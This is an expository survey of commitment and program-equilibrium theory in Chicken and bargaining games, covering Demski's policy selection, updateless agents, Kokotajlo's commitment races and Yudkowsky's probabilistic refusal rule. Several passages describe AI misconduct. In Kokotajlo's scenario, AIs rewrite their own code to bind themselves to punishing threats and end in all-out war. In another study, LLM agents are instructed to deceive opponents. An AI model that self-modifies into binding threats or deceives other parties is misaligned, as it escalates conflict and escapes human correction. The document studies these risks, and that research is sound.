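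Tennenholtz's theorem describes the outcomes that programs can reach by comparing their texts. Cooper and colleagues proved that programs that use simulation instead can't reach all of these outcomes unless they share a source of randomness.

In another approach, Critch and colleagues designed a program that looks for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. They proved that two such programs cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The argument doesn't depend on the payoffs, so the same programs would both swerve in Chicken if "swerve" replaced "cooperate" in their code. They would also crash into any opponent that always goes straight, because no valid proof could show that the opponent will swerve.

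These designs let drivers agree without writing identical code, but only if the drivers want the same outcome. A program can recognize an opponent written to win just as reliably as one written to agree.

### Signing the same contract

Kalai and colleagues worked out how players could reach a similar range of outcomes with lawyers, advertisements or contracts instead of programs. They call all of these commitment devices. A device responds to the other player's device, not to the resulting action. For two shops, an advertisement therefore has to determine a price for every advertisement the competitor might place, which rules out a promise to undercut any price by $50.

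Commitment is also voluntary in their model. A player can choose an action instead of committing, and the other player's device then can't react to which action it was. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for any two-player game with a finite number of actions, some collection of devices makes every outcome above the players' minimum payoffs an equilibrium. Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, theirs includes outcomes in which chance assigns matching roles to the players. In one of their examples, players with equal payoffs can get at most 3.125 each using Tennenholtz's programs, but 5 each using these devices.

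With the payoffs used here for Chicken, the two theorems allow the same average payoffs, but the devices offer a different way to reach them. Each driver signs a contract and puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, A goes straight and B swerves. If they differ, B goes straight and A swerves. A driver who picks a number at random has an even chance of winning, whatever the other driver writes. The drivers can therefore hold a fair lottery without the coin toss or referee they needed before.

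The contract protects both drivers only if both sign it. To make signing an equilibrium, each driver can also commit to go straight if the contracts don't match. But there are many possible contracts, including one in which A always wins, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledged that the players would need a high degree of coordination. They thought two people were unlikely to choose the same contract without communicating, but fairly likely to if they could talk first, even if nothing they said was binding.

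This is plausible when a buyer and a seller both want a deal and only need to agree on its terms. It is harder in Chicken, because a driver may gain by announcing early that they will accept only one contract. If the other driver believes this, the announcement decides the winner before anyone signs. Schelling's bargainers faced the same problem with their firm offers.

### Which games a first commitment leaves unchanged

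In these theorems, the players choose their programs or devices at the same time. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) let players commit in sequence. An absolute commitment can't be changed once made, and it can depend on the content of other players' commitments. They had in mind smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, where others can usually read them.

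In a simple example, one player has a coin and can hand it over or keep it, and a second player then decides whether to start a nuclear war. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin, because nobody would really start a war over it. But if the second player can commit to starting the war unless the coin is handed over, the first player hands it over.

Such threats get more complicated when players can also commit to how they will respond to each other's commitments. British prime ministers leave secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy who can read the letter and has already given orders to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. A new prime minister can no longer deter this enemy by ordering retaliation. But if Britain commits first, it can threaten to attack unless the enemy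 gives up its plans to retaliate.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if adding absolute commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They consider only equilibria in which players would follow their strategies at every stage, as in backward induction. A game is resilient if all players have the same favorite outcome and would reach it anyway, since nobody can gain by committing. They proved that checking resilience is computationally intractable in general, although there is an efficient method for two-player games in which players take turns and see every earlier move.

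Chicken, which they did not analyze, is not resilient, because if only one driver can commit, that driver wins by committing to go straight. This holds even if the driver acts second, as B did with the rule "always go straight".

Landis and Schwartzbach also proved that a game that is resilient when several players can commit remains resilient when fewer can, but the reverse isn't true. They constructed a three-player game in which no player can change the result by committing alone, but one player can do so by threatening another who is also able to commit. The third player can defeat this threat by committing before it is made, but not after. So more elaborate commitments don't eliminate the advantage of going first, and may create one where none existed.

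In one trading system, a seller publishes a digital fingerprint of an item, and both sides put down deposits. If the buyer claims that the item never arrived, the system checks what the seller sent against the fingerprint, and a buyer who lied loses their deposit. Ordinarily, an honest sale is the equilibrium. But a seller who commits first can threaten to withhold the item unless the buyer commits to a false complaint. A buyer who values the item enough will comply and lose their deposit. The seller gains nothing from this, so the attack requires some malice.

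The other system settles disputes by asking an outside judge who is right more than half the time. A false complaint might succeed, so the seller has no motive to demand one, and the threat is also too weak to force the buyer to comply. Landis and Schwartzbach proved that this system is resilient. A designer can therefore sometimes remove the advantage of committing first by changing what each side stands to gain or lose, though two drivers already playing Chicken can't do this.

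### Learners that can predict each other

The theorems show which programs would be stable, but not whether players would find them. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, tested this with simple learning agents. If both agents swerved, each got 30, and if they crashed, each got -30. If only one swerved, it got 0 and the other got 40. Two agents who both swerved therefore did better than two who took turns winning, who would average 20 each. This is not the case in the version of Chicken used in this report.

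Each agent's policy consisted of four probabilities. One was the chance that it predicted its opponent before acting. The other three were its chances of swerving when it made no prediction, when it predicted that the opponent would swerve, and when it predicted that the opponent would go straight. To stop endless mutual prediction, each agent had to have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting without a prediction. The agents adjusted their policies after each round, and Hutter usually ran 100 experiments of 1,000 adjustments each.

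Naive learners adjusted their policies as if their opponent's policy would stay the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both learned to defect every time. In Chicken, one learned to always go straight and the other to always swerve. Small differences between their starting policies decided which one won, so the agents settled on an order of moves by accident.

Hutter compared them with learners that anticipated the opponent's next learning step and tried to influence it. The two methods tested were LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) and SOS (stable opponent shaping). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both usually led to cooperation, and pairs of LOLA learners finished with about 29 points each, out of 30 for full cooperation.

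In Chicken, a learner could use the same ability to force the opponent to give way. One successful SOS learner had access to the opponent's likely action but learned to ignore it, and moved towards going straight every time without making a prediction. Hutter compared this to throwing out the steering wheel.

How well this worked depended on the look-ahead rate, the size of the adjustment the learner expected from the opponent. The opponent's real adjustment rate was 1. The table shows the average final payoff of the learner in each row when two LOLA learners played Chicken.

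| Learner's look-ahead rate | Opponent's rate is 1 | Opponent's rate is 3 | Opponent's rate is 10 | Opponent's rate is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

A rate of 3 was the best choice, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, against every opponent. Looking further ahead did not help, and learners with a rate of 10 nearly always gave way to those with a rate of 1 or 3. Hutter suggested that predictions based on the opponent's current direction become unreliable over a large adjustment.

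If two people each choose a learner to play for them, both should therefore choose a rate of 3. But when two such learners play each other, they average about 21, barely more than the 20 that naive learners get. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same choice gives both people nearly the full benefit of cooperation, but in Chicken, the ability to predict and influence the opponent mostly gives players a new way to compete.

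It can also cause a crash. LOLA and SOS originally used an approximate calculation. When Hutter used this version with high look-ahead rates, both learners could end up going straight and getting -30. Each expected the other to adjust towards swerving, so neither had a reason to adjust itself. This happened with SOS too, even though it was designed to prevent learners from expecting too much of each other. With the exact calculation, some intermediate rates made mutual swerving the most likely result for LOLA, but SOS did no better than naive learning.

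These agents were very simple, and the results apply only to the learning methods and payoffs that Hutter tested. But the results show that agents can fail to find a peaceful equilibrium even when they have the information needed to sustain one.

### Language models as players

Language models can write and interpret much more varied strategies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether models could predict a program's behavior from its code. For each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a model had to say whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

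The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly 88% of the time after Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed comments and replaced revealing class names, and 84% of the time after they scrambled nearly all the names in the code. Models made more mistakes with programs that used randomness. The test was easier than predicting a rival in a program game, because the opponent's behavior was fixed and didn't depend on the program's code.

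They then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent submitted ten programs, and before writing a new one it could read the opponent's previous program and the earlier results. Some agents simply tried to maximize their own payoffs, some had instructions to do so without deception, and some had instructions to deceive where it helped. The agents wrote programs that analyzed the opponent's code, and the deceptive agents sometimes included feints, but they didn't do substantially better than their opponents.

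The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which they moved around a grid collecting coins. Collecting a coin of the opponent's color earned a point but took two from the opponent. Neither game is Chicken. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is a good reply to a defector, but in Chicken the corresponding reply causes a crash. The results make program games more realistic, but they don't show whether language models would agree on who should give way.

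*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code. A player then responds to the model's interpretation instead of looking for an exact copy or a formal proof. An extra space in the code would no longer cause a crash, but the players could still crash if a model misread the code.

Suppose two drivers in Chicken each swerve if they recognize the other as peaceful, but drive straight if they mistake the other for an aggressor. If each independently makes that mistake with probability e, they average -10e². At an error rate of 12%, which o4-mini's best score would imply if its mistakes carried over to this task, the average is -0.144, slightly worse than the -0.1 from ordinary Chicken's mixed equilibrium. Aggression would still be strongly deterred. If the other driver mistook an aggressor for a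 peaceful driver 12% of the time and swerved, the aggressor would average -8.68.

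## Choosing a policy before thinking about the other player

In a program game, the players submit finished programs. But each player has to think before writing one, and may use some of that time to predict what the other will write. A driver who realizes that the other's program will always go straight does best by submitting one that swerves. So each driver might do better by choosing a program before thinking about the other driver.

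### Earlier and later in logical time

In 2018, the decision theorist Abram Demski described this kind of ordering as logical time. Suppose a chess player considers moving her bishop, plays out the rest of the game in her head and loses, so she leaves the bishop where it is. Although the imagined game never takes place, the real game depends on its outcome and so comes later in logical time.

Predicting the other player also puts an agent later, because her decision then depends on her prediction. Two agents who try to predict each other are competing to be later. Demski pointed out that this isn't always wise, since in Chicken a player in a sense wants to be earlier.

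In a Nash equilibrium, each player seems to move after the other. If A goes straight and B swerves, each driver makes the best reply to the other's choice, as if each had seen the other choose first. Demski thought that whether this is a flaw in game theory depends on whether logical time can contain loops. If it can't, game theorists are assuming something impossible. Accurate prediction may create such loops, much as time travel would.

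Demski also argued that every game is a repeated game in logical time. An agent can forecast how a game will go by examining simpler versions of it, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, the agent can cooperate if its opponent cooperated in those simpler versions, which gives the opponent a reason to cooperate in them. But the same approach also allows bullying in Chicken, where an agent could examine the simpler versions to find out whether going straight teaches the other driver to swerve, and if so, always go straight.

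Demski offered logical time only as an informal aid to intuition, and he wanted any formal definition to come from working out which logical facts depend on which. One commenter asked when agents would have an incentive to use compatible notions of logical time. This matters in Chicken because each driver would prefer a notion that puts their own decision first.

A simple model of logical time uses a program that proves every theorem in order of proof length, shortest first. A statement's position in logical time is the time at which the program proves it, so a driver's move is early if a short proof shows what it will be.

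The model has a problem when agents reason from different axioms, because proof length and strength of axioms can put the same two decisions in opposite orders. A predictor with stronger axioms may find a short proof of what an agent will do, even though the agent can't find one itself. As far as the agent can tell, the prediction comes first and the agent can't affect it. An outsider can see that the prediction depends on the agent's decision, and that the agent would do better by acting as if it controlled the predictor.

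### Stopping a logical inductor early

A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them as it computes. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on the statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. Before it has calculated the trillionth digit of pi, it might give a probability of 50% that the digit is even. After it has calculated the digit, that probability will be close to 0% or 100%. With enough computing time, it also learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove, so a single scale of computing time can largely replace the two conflicting scales.

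Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, used this scale to design an agent that decides in two stages. Suppose the agent can run its logical inductor for n steps, and let f(n) be a much smaller number, such as the logarithm of n. The agent first runs the inductor to step f(n) and uses its beliefs at that point to choose a policy for acting on the beliefs the inductor will have at step n. The agent then runs the inductor to step n and follows the policy. If n is a million and f(n) is the logarithm to base 2, the agent chooses its policy after about 20 steps.

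Writing m for f(n), the agent chooses the policy p with the highest value of

E_m(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p).

Here U(x) is the payoff in problem x, and E_m is the average payoff expected at step m. The formula uses x instead of n because n may be too large for the agent to have informative beliefs about it so early. The agent therefore estimates how the policy would do across all problems in which it would pause at the same early step. Occasionally it tries a random policy instead, to learn the results of policies it would otherwise never use.

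An agent could also become easier to predict by thinking less before choosing an action, but *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier sketch of the same proposal, points out that this would make it less intelligent. Choosing a policy early lets other players predict how the agent will respond, while the agent can still use everything it learns later.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Demski's method handles a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. An agent that simulates the predictor can find out whether box B is full. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more either way, so it takes both. The predictor can't run the agent's whole computation, but it can work out that such an agent will take both boxes. It therefore leaves box B empty, and the agent gets only $1,000.

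Suppose the predictor has time for g(n) steps, which is fewer than n but many more than f(n). When the agent chooses its policy, it doesn't know what the predictor will do. But the choice takes only f(n) steps, so the agent can expect the predictor to work out which policy it chooses, and to fill box B if that policy is to take only box B. The agent chooses this policy and gets $1,000,000. After choosing, it still has enough computing power to find out that box B is full, but it follows its policy and leaves the other box.

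The best policy depends on how the predictor behaves. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only box B, the agent can take only box B with 96% probability, taking both boxes otherwise, and average $1,000,040. If the predictor instead puts in $10,000 for each percentage point of confidence, the same policy averages only $960,040, and the agent's best policy is to always take only box B.

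The early beliefs don't have to be certain for this to work. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* argued that an agent that relied on proofs would have more trouble, because it would have to decide early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent will do, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's proofs are reliable. The commenter thought it very unlikely that any moment would meet both conditions. A logical inductor can come to trust the predictor without proving that it is reliable, so there is probably a suitable moment for it to decide.

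### How early is too early

The choice of f also matters in a version of Counterfactual Mugging where Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. The agent pays if it chooses its policy before its inductor can calculate the digit, because paying looks better on average while either result still seems possible. With a smaller f, the agent also pays when the digit is easier to calculate, but it needs a larger n before it chooses sensible policies. Demski described this as a real trade-off, because an agent that wants to pay even for easy digits has to take "crazier possibilities" seriously.

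The agent should therefore choose its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns anything that it would be better off not reacting to. Demski admitted that he had no principled way to find this point. He doubted that there was a principled way to choose f, but he expected that something formal could be said about it. He called policy selection a "dirty trick" that gives no insight into the underlying problem, though he knew of no other trick that solved so many problems at once.

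Richard Ngo, a commenter, suggested choosing the policy in more stages. The agent would use even earlier beliefs, from step f(f(n)), to decide how to choose a policy using its beliefs at step f(n). Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the problem, replied that this adds protection against learning too much, but also makes the agent rely more on its very early beliefs, which lead to sillier decisions. The agent still has to decide how early the first stage should be. Soto thought no general solution exists, because an agent can't know exactly which information it should react to unless it has already thought for a long time or happened to start with the right beliefs.

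Another limitation is that the agent is stuck with the policy it chooses, even if more thinking would have led it to a better one. A clever policy might imitate better ones as it discovers them, but Demski wanted something that could keep reconsidering its policy without undermining itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later examined when agents keep their own properties over time and sketched basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

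### Two drivers who choose their policies early

Suppose two of Demski's agents play Chicken, and A chooses its policy after 20 steps and B after 1,000. If B can work out A's policy in that time, and A expects this, A's policy will be to always go straight and B's will be to swerve.

Under Dai's rule about simulation, the driver with less computing power won at Chicken. Here a driver with more power can win too, by using little of it before choosing a policy. But B can do the same. If B chooses after 19 steps and A can follow B's reasoning, B wins. A would then prefer to choose after 18 steps, and so on. In Demski's method, each driver wants a smaller f than the other's.

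Choosing earlier means relying on cruder beliefs, which limits this race. Suppose each driver independently picks one of six stages at which to choose a policy. Policies chosen earlier do worse in ways unrelated to the race, and this loss grows quickly the earlier the choice is made. The driver who chooses earlier wins. If both choose at the same stage, they play the mixed equilibrium and average -0.1 before subtracting the loss.

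| Stages before the last | Cost | Payoff if the other driver chooses later | Payoff if both choose at this stage | Payoff if the other driver chooses earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | not possible | -0.1 | -1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | -0.2 | -1.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | -0.4 | -1.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | -0.8 | -1.7 |
| 4 | 1.5 | -0.5 | -1.6 | -2.5 |
| 5 | 3.1 | -2.1 | -3.2 | not possible |

If one driver chooses at the last stage, the other's best reply is to choose one stage earlier. The best reply to that is to choose two stages before the last, and the drivers keep choosing earlier than each other until one of them chooses four stages before the last. Going even earlier would give the other driver -2.1, so that driver does better to choose at the last stage and get -1. But then the first driver no longer needs to choose so early, and the cycle starts again, so no pair of stages is stable.

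There is a symmetric equilibrium in which the drivers randomize. Each chooses a policy four stages early 44% of the time and three stages early 37% of the time, and never waits until the last stage. Each averages -0.98, which is almost as bad as giving way from the start. Drivers who had many rounds in which to commit also did almost that badly, but here most of the loss comes from poor policies instead of crashes.

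These penalties are only illustrative. If choosing early carried no penalty, both drivers would choose at the earliest stage. If choosing even one stage early carried a penalty above 1.1, both would wait until the last. The race is worst between these extremes, where both drivers are still tempted to choose early but the penalty hurts them.

### A race to decide with the least information

Demski said little in 2017 about what would happen when agents like his met each other. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019), he argued that such meetings reveal a flaw in updateless decision theory. An updateless agent does well against ordinary agents because it can commit to going straight and they have to respond. It prefers to have the option of moving first in every game, since deciding earlier is never worse if one of the choices is to decide later.

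When two updateless agents meet, each wants to understand how the other will respond to it, but each also wants to settle its own policy before learning what the other has done. Demski called this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The race gives the agents less time to choose a policy, which is harder to choose than a single action because it has to cover many possible situations.

He compared the agents to players who write their decisions on slips of paper without looking at each other's. Ordinary players also choose without seeing each other's move, but they can use past experience to guess which equilibrium they are in. Suppose drivers of red cars have always gone straight and drivers of blue cars have always swerved. When a red car meets a blue one, the drivers can use this pattern to avoid a crash, but only if they consult their memories before choosing their policies.

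Demski doubted that updateless agents could solve this by reasoning from behind a "veil of ignorance", as some moral philosophers ask people to do when choosing fair rules. An agent that sets aside what it knows can still coordinate with other versions of itself, because they start from the same beliefs. But it has no reason to expect a different agent to set aside the same knowledge or to be left with the same beliefs.

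Demski still thought that agents should be updateless about facts they observe in the world. He had come to doubt that they should be updateless about logical facts, which they discover by thinking, though he was uncomfortable treating the two kinds so differently. He suggested that agents might learn from experience when to act as if they were updateless, but he wasn't sure this would help them coordinate.

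### Commitment races

Two months later, Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on risks from AI, named the problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019). He described agents that gain by committing as soon as possible and may end up in a disaster as a result.

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. He calls them consequentialists, using the word more narrowly than most philosophers do. If somebody threatens such an agent, it considers what will happen if it refuses, but it doesn't care whether the threat was unfair or why the other party is able to make it. He describes these agents as both bullies and cowards. They make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

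An agent in this situation wants to commit first, which Kokotajlo measures by each agent's own sequence of learning and deciding, not by the clock. When an agent chooses, it gives way only to commitments it has already learned about. Suppose A throws out its steering wheel on Monday and B throws out its own on Friday. If by then B hasn't heard about A's wheel or worked out that A would throw it out, B isn't too late in Kokotajlo's sense. Neither driver gives way, and they crash.

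Agents can avoid giving way by committing before they learn about each other, but they also know less then about what their commitments will lead to. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then change their own code so that they will resist and severely punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its limit. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

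The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are standard answers to how people should divide the gains from a deal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose A and B have ten units of a resource to share, each unit is worth one point, and both get nothing if they don't agree. A can use all ten, but B can use at most five. The Nash solution gives each of them five units, because that makes the product highest. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 6.7 units and B about 3.3, because A could have gained twice as much as B.

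If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands total 11.7 units when only ten exist. Each asks for no more than a recognized standard of fairness allows, but each has promised to treat the other's demand as bullying. Both would have preferred either solution to a war.

Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early affects an AI before it is wise enough to foresee this and make a better commitment. The AI has to weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the risk that others will commit first. All the agents would be better off if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner.

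Another objection is that people seldom make devastating threats, even though they could benefit from the same logic. Kokotajlo answers that an AI may find it much easier to bind itself, because it can change its own code, and easier to prove that it has done so. Reputation may also restrain it less. He doesn't claim that disaster is the likely outcome, and he ends the post by saying he isn't certain the problem is big. But in a note added in 2020, he called it one of the most important things to think about.

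### Looking away, exceptions and safe topics

One commenter suggested that drivers could refuse to learn about each other's commitments. A driver wearing a blindfold can't see that the other has thrown out the steering wheel, and if both wear blindfolds, neither gains by throwing it out. This resembles Schelling's point about bargainers who can't receive messages. But a driver without a blindfold can still see that the other is wearing one. Another participant replied that choosing not to look is much like making a commitment, because the driver acts on what they already believe and hopes the other will adapt. If both drivers put on blindfolds and each expects the other to give way, they will crash.

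Commitments can also include exceptions. A driver might promise to go straight unless the other driver has already committed, or unless some new fact makes this unwise. But choosing the exceptions takes time. While doing so, the driver may discover that a certain opponent will go straight regardless and add an exception for that opponent, and so give way while still deciding what to commit to.

Kokotajlo later suggested a more cautious approach. An AI could keep improving its general beliefs but avoid thinking in detail about what potentially hostile agents might do until it had found a good way to bargain. This would weaken the link between thinking longer and moving later, which is the source of the trouble in policy selection. The approach depends on whether the AI can tell which topics are safe to think about. A driver can probably study road surfaces without learning whether the opponent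 will swerve, but might learn this by studying game theory.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), made a more confident proposal. It argued that an agent can easily resist the influence of others by not simulating them until it has committed. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thought the proposal might keep a small conflict from becoming a disaster if two agents' commitments overlapped only slightly. In the example above, the proposal would have to settle a dispute over 1.7 units.

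Yudkowsky thinks sane agents wouldn't get into such races, because they could refuse to reward whoever commits first. Soto's argument is about a different hope, that an updateless agent doesn't need to race because it can always act as it would have committed to act.

### Why being updateless does not end the race

Some people had concluded from this that superintelligent AIs would be updateless and avoid commitment races. Soto argued in 2024 that this only moves the problem into the agent's prior, the beliefs it had before learning anything about the other player. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, had also questioned whether agents could be fully updateless, rather than only partly so through policy selection.

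A driver who plans to give the best reply to whatever the other does avoids a crash but can be exploited, like the driver whose rule was to do the opposite. Ignoring what the other does prevents this kind of exploitation but risks a crash. An updateless driver has to choose between these risks in advance, based only on its prior.

In a simple model, the better policy depends on the driver's prior. Suppose a driver assigns probability h to the other driver having already committed to going straight, and expects that otherwise the other will find out the driver's policy and give the best reply to it. Always going straight then averages 1 - 11h. Waiting and giving the best reply gets -1, because the other goes straight in either case. Going straight is therefore better if h is below 2/11, or about 18%.

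If both drivers start with h at 10%, each expects -0.1 from always going straight, which is better than -1, so both do so and crash. If one driver starts at 10% and the other at 25%, the second expects -1.75 from going straight, so it waits and the first one wins. Each driver chooses the best policy according to its own prior, but whether they crash depends on both priors.

A driver could try to improve its estimate of h before choosing. But to do this it must learn what the other driver is likely to do, and it may then give way. Soto pointed out that the same problem arises if an agent learns everything first and then decides which information to use. Others can exploit that decision if it depends on what the agent has learned, and if it doesn't, the agent has in effect chosen its policy from its prior.

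Yudkowsky objected to the idea that updateless agents would be afraid of information. In his view, learning means responding to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted, so an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. Others could harm it for knowing something only if they were willing to lose something themselves. Soto agreed that the agent can learn whatever it likes, but said the difficulty is choosing how its actions should depend on what it learns. No rule for this works well with every prior, he argued, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

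This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's point about information, but it doesn't show that clashes would be common. Soto thought superintelligent AIs might find many topics safe to think about and coordinate without trouble, but he warned against assuming they would manage it just because they were intelligent. As a program gets better at the board game Go, beating a human gets easier, but beating a copy of itself doesn't. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate and also better ways to take a little more for themselves. He put the chance that most superintelligent AIs would coordinate easily without commitment races at less than 50%.

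One commenter proposed that agents be updateless about what they observe but always react to what they work out by thinking, a position Demski had leaned toward in 2019. Such agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so a race to think less would be pointless. The commenter accepted that they would lose out in some situations. In Chicken, for example, an agent would swerve if it worked out that the other would go straight.

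Soto's main reply was that other agents might not follow the same rule. If he were sure that everybody else would stop trying to exploit what others work out, he would gladly stop too. But a driver who expects the other driver to react to its conclusions has a reason to commit before thinking. The commenter didn't see why a few such drivers would be a serious problem. That depends on how many there are, much as the success of Bob, the mutant who defected among cooperators, depended on how many others were like him.

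Another commenter questioned whether either agent can be first. If each agent is a fixed algorithm, its answer was settled before it started calculating, and it only discovers that answer. Soto accepted that both answers are already mathematical facts, but replied that neither agent knows them in advance. While it is still deciding, an agent may believe that one choice makes a certain response from the other agent more likely, for instance because the other agent is simulating it. It can act on that belief by committing early, even if an outsider with unlimited computing power could have predicted both answers from the start.

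Perhaps the most far-reaching reply was that updatelessness doesn't cause the problem. On this view, people want a decision theory that tells an agent what to do in any situation, but this is achievable only in very simple single-player cases. Soto largely agreed, and thought the obstacle probably comes from interaction between agents, at least as current models describe it. He added that practical measures suited to real agents might still greatly reduce the problem, even if no theory removes it for every possible prior.

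## Refusing to reward the player who commits first

Committing first helps only if the other player then gives way. In a reply to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky said that commitment races occur only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet an agent that seems committed.

### Threats and offers

His view builds on a distinction between threats and offers that he made as early as 2009. The driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker makes an offer, to do something the traveler wants in return for $100. A threat is roughly a promise to do harm that would be pointless if it couldn't change the other person's behavior. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. If they ignored her, she would gain nothing by holding it.

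People have little reason to threaten someone who is known to ignore threats, whereas a traveler who ignored offers would die in the desert. By this test, throwing out the steering wheel is a threat, because a driver who knew that the other would go straight regardless would keep the wheel and swerve.

The test is harder to apply to bargaining. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree on a split. One insists on $6, and the other refuses to take less than $5. If neither gives in, both get nothing, so each position may hurt them both. Yudkowsky objects only to the demand for $6, because he thinks $5 is fair. A player therefore needs some standard for what each side should get in order to tell a threat from a legitimate refusal.

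### Agreeing slightly less than five times in six

Yudkowsky's own example is the Ultimatum game, a version of this game. One player, the proposer, demands $6 out of $10, and both players get nothing unless the responder agrees. The proposer earns $6 if the responder always agrees, but a responder who always refuses gets nothing either. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then earns slightly less than $5 on average (5/6 of $6), and would have done better to ask for a fair share of $5.

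The responder averages about $3.33, compared with $4 for agreeing every time, and about one case in six ends with nothing for either player. The same rule works for larger demands if the responder agrees to them less often. The table shows the probability of agreement at which each demand earns exactly $5 on average, so the responder should agree slightly less often than the table shows.

| Demand | Probability of agreement | Responder's average | Responder's payoff from always agreeing |
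|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5 |
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 63% | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | $1 |

Almost all of the loss falls on the responder, who averages $1.67 less than under an even split. A player who demands $6 averages nearly as much as one who asks for $5, so the rule removes the profit from an unfair demand but barely punishes it.

Unlike flat refusal, this rule does little damage when the players disagree slightly about what is fair. If the other player honestly believes that $5.10 is fair, the responder still agrees about 98% of the time. Yudkowsky stressed that he wouldn't be locked into conflict with somebody who demanded $6, or look for ways to threaten them back. He also said that the other player couldn't get around the rule by committing earlier.

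### The same rule in Chicken

Suppose B throws out the steering wheel, and A responds by going straight with probability r. B gets 1 if A swerves and -10 if A doesn't, so B averages 1 - 11r. If r is just above 1/11, this is less than the 0 B would get if both swerved. A then averages about -1.82, compared with -1 for always swerving. If B would otherwise have expected only the -0.1 of the mixed equilibrium, A has to go straight slightly more than 10% of the time to leave B worse off for committing, which lowers A's average to about -1.9.

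A worse crash doesn't make the rule much worse for A. If a crash gives each driver -C, A needs to go straight with a probability just above 1/(C + 1). For a crash at -1,000, this is about one time in a thousand, and A's average payoff is still about -2.

The rule greatly lowers A's average payoff if B has much less to lose than A. If a crash gives B -2 and A -1,000, A has to go straight a third of the time to make B's commitment unprofitable, and A then averages about -334. A driver who doesn't much mind crashing can therefore still commit first and pressure a driver with far more to lose into swerving.

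A's random choice must also be unpredictable, even to someone who can read A's program. If B can foresee it, B throws out the wheel only when A is going to swerve, which happens in ten cases out of eleven, and averages 0.91.

### Opponents who have already committed

The rule protects A only against drivers who expect it and respond to it. Nothing A does now will deter a driver who committed without thinking about A. Against that driver, the rule only lowers A's payoff, by about 0.82 on average. For the rule to work, A has to have it before B decides, and B has to know or predict this, so the order of moves matters again.

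The earlier model of an updateless driver shows how much this matters. In that model, the other driver has already committed with probability h and otherwise gives the best reply to A's policy. A now has a third option, which is to use the proportional rule if the other driver is set on going straight and to swerve otherwise.

| Chance that the other driver has already committed | Always go straight | Proportional rule | Always give the best reply |
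|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | -0.09 | -1 |
| 30% | -2.30 | -0.55 | -1 |
| 70% | -6.70 | -1.27 | -1 |

A does better with the proportional rule than by giving way as long as h is below 55%, so the rule is worth using even if many opponents can't be deterred. But if h is below about 11%, A does better still by always going straight. A driver who expects nearly everyone else to respond sensibly is therefore tempted to be a bully. The temptation disappears if enough of the others use the proportional rule too, because a driver gains nothing by bullying them.

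One participant in the discussion with Kokotajlo objected that bullies can reason the same way as the players who resist them. A bully may think that compromising would weaken its bargaining position, and adopt a firm rule against accepting a fair split. Resistance works only if the bully responds to incentives, and the bully assumes the same about its victims.

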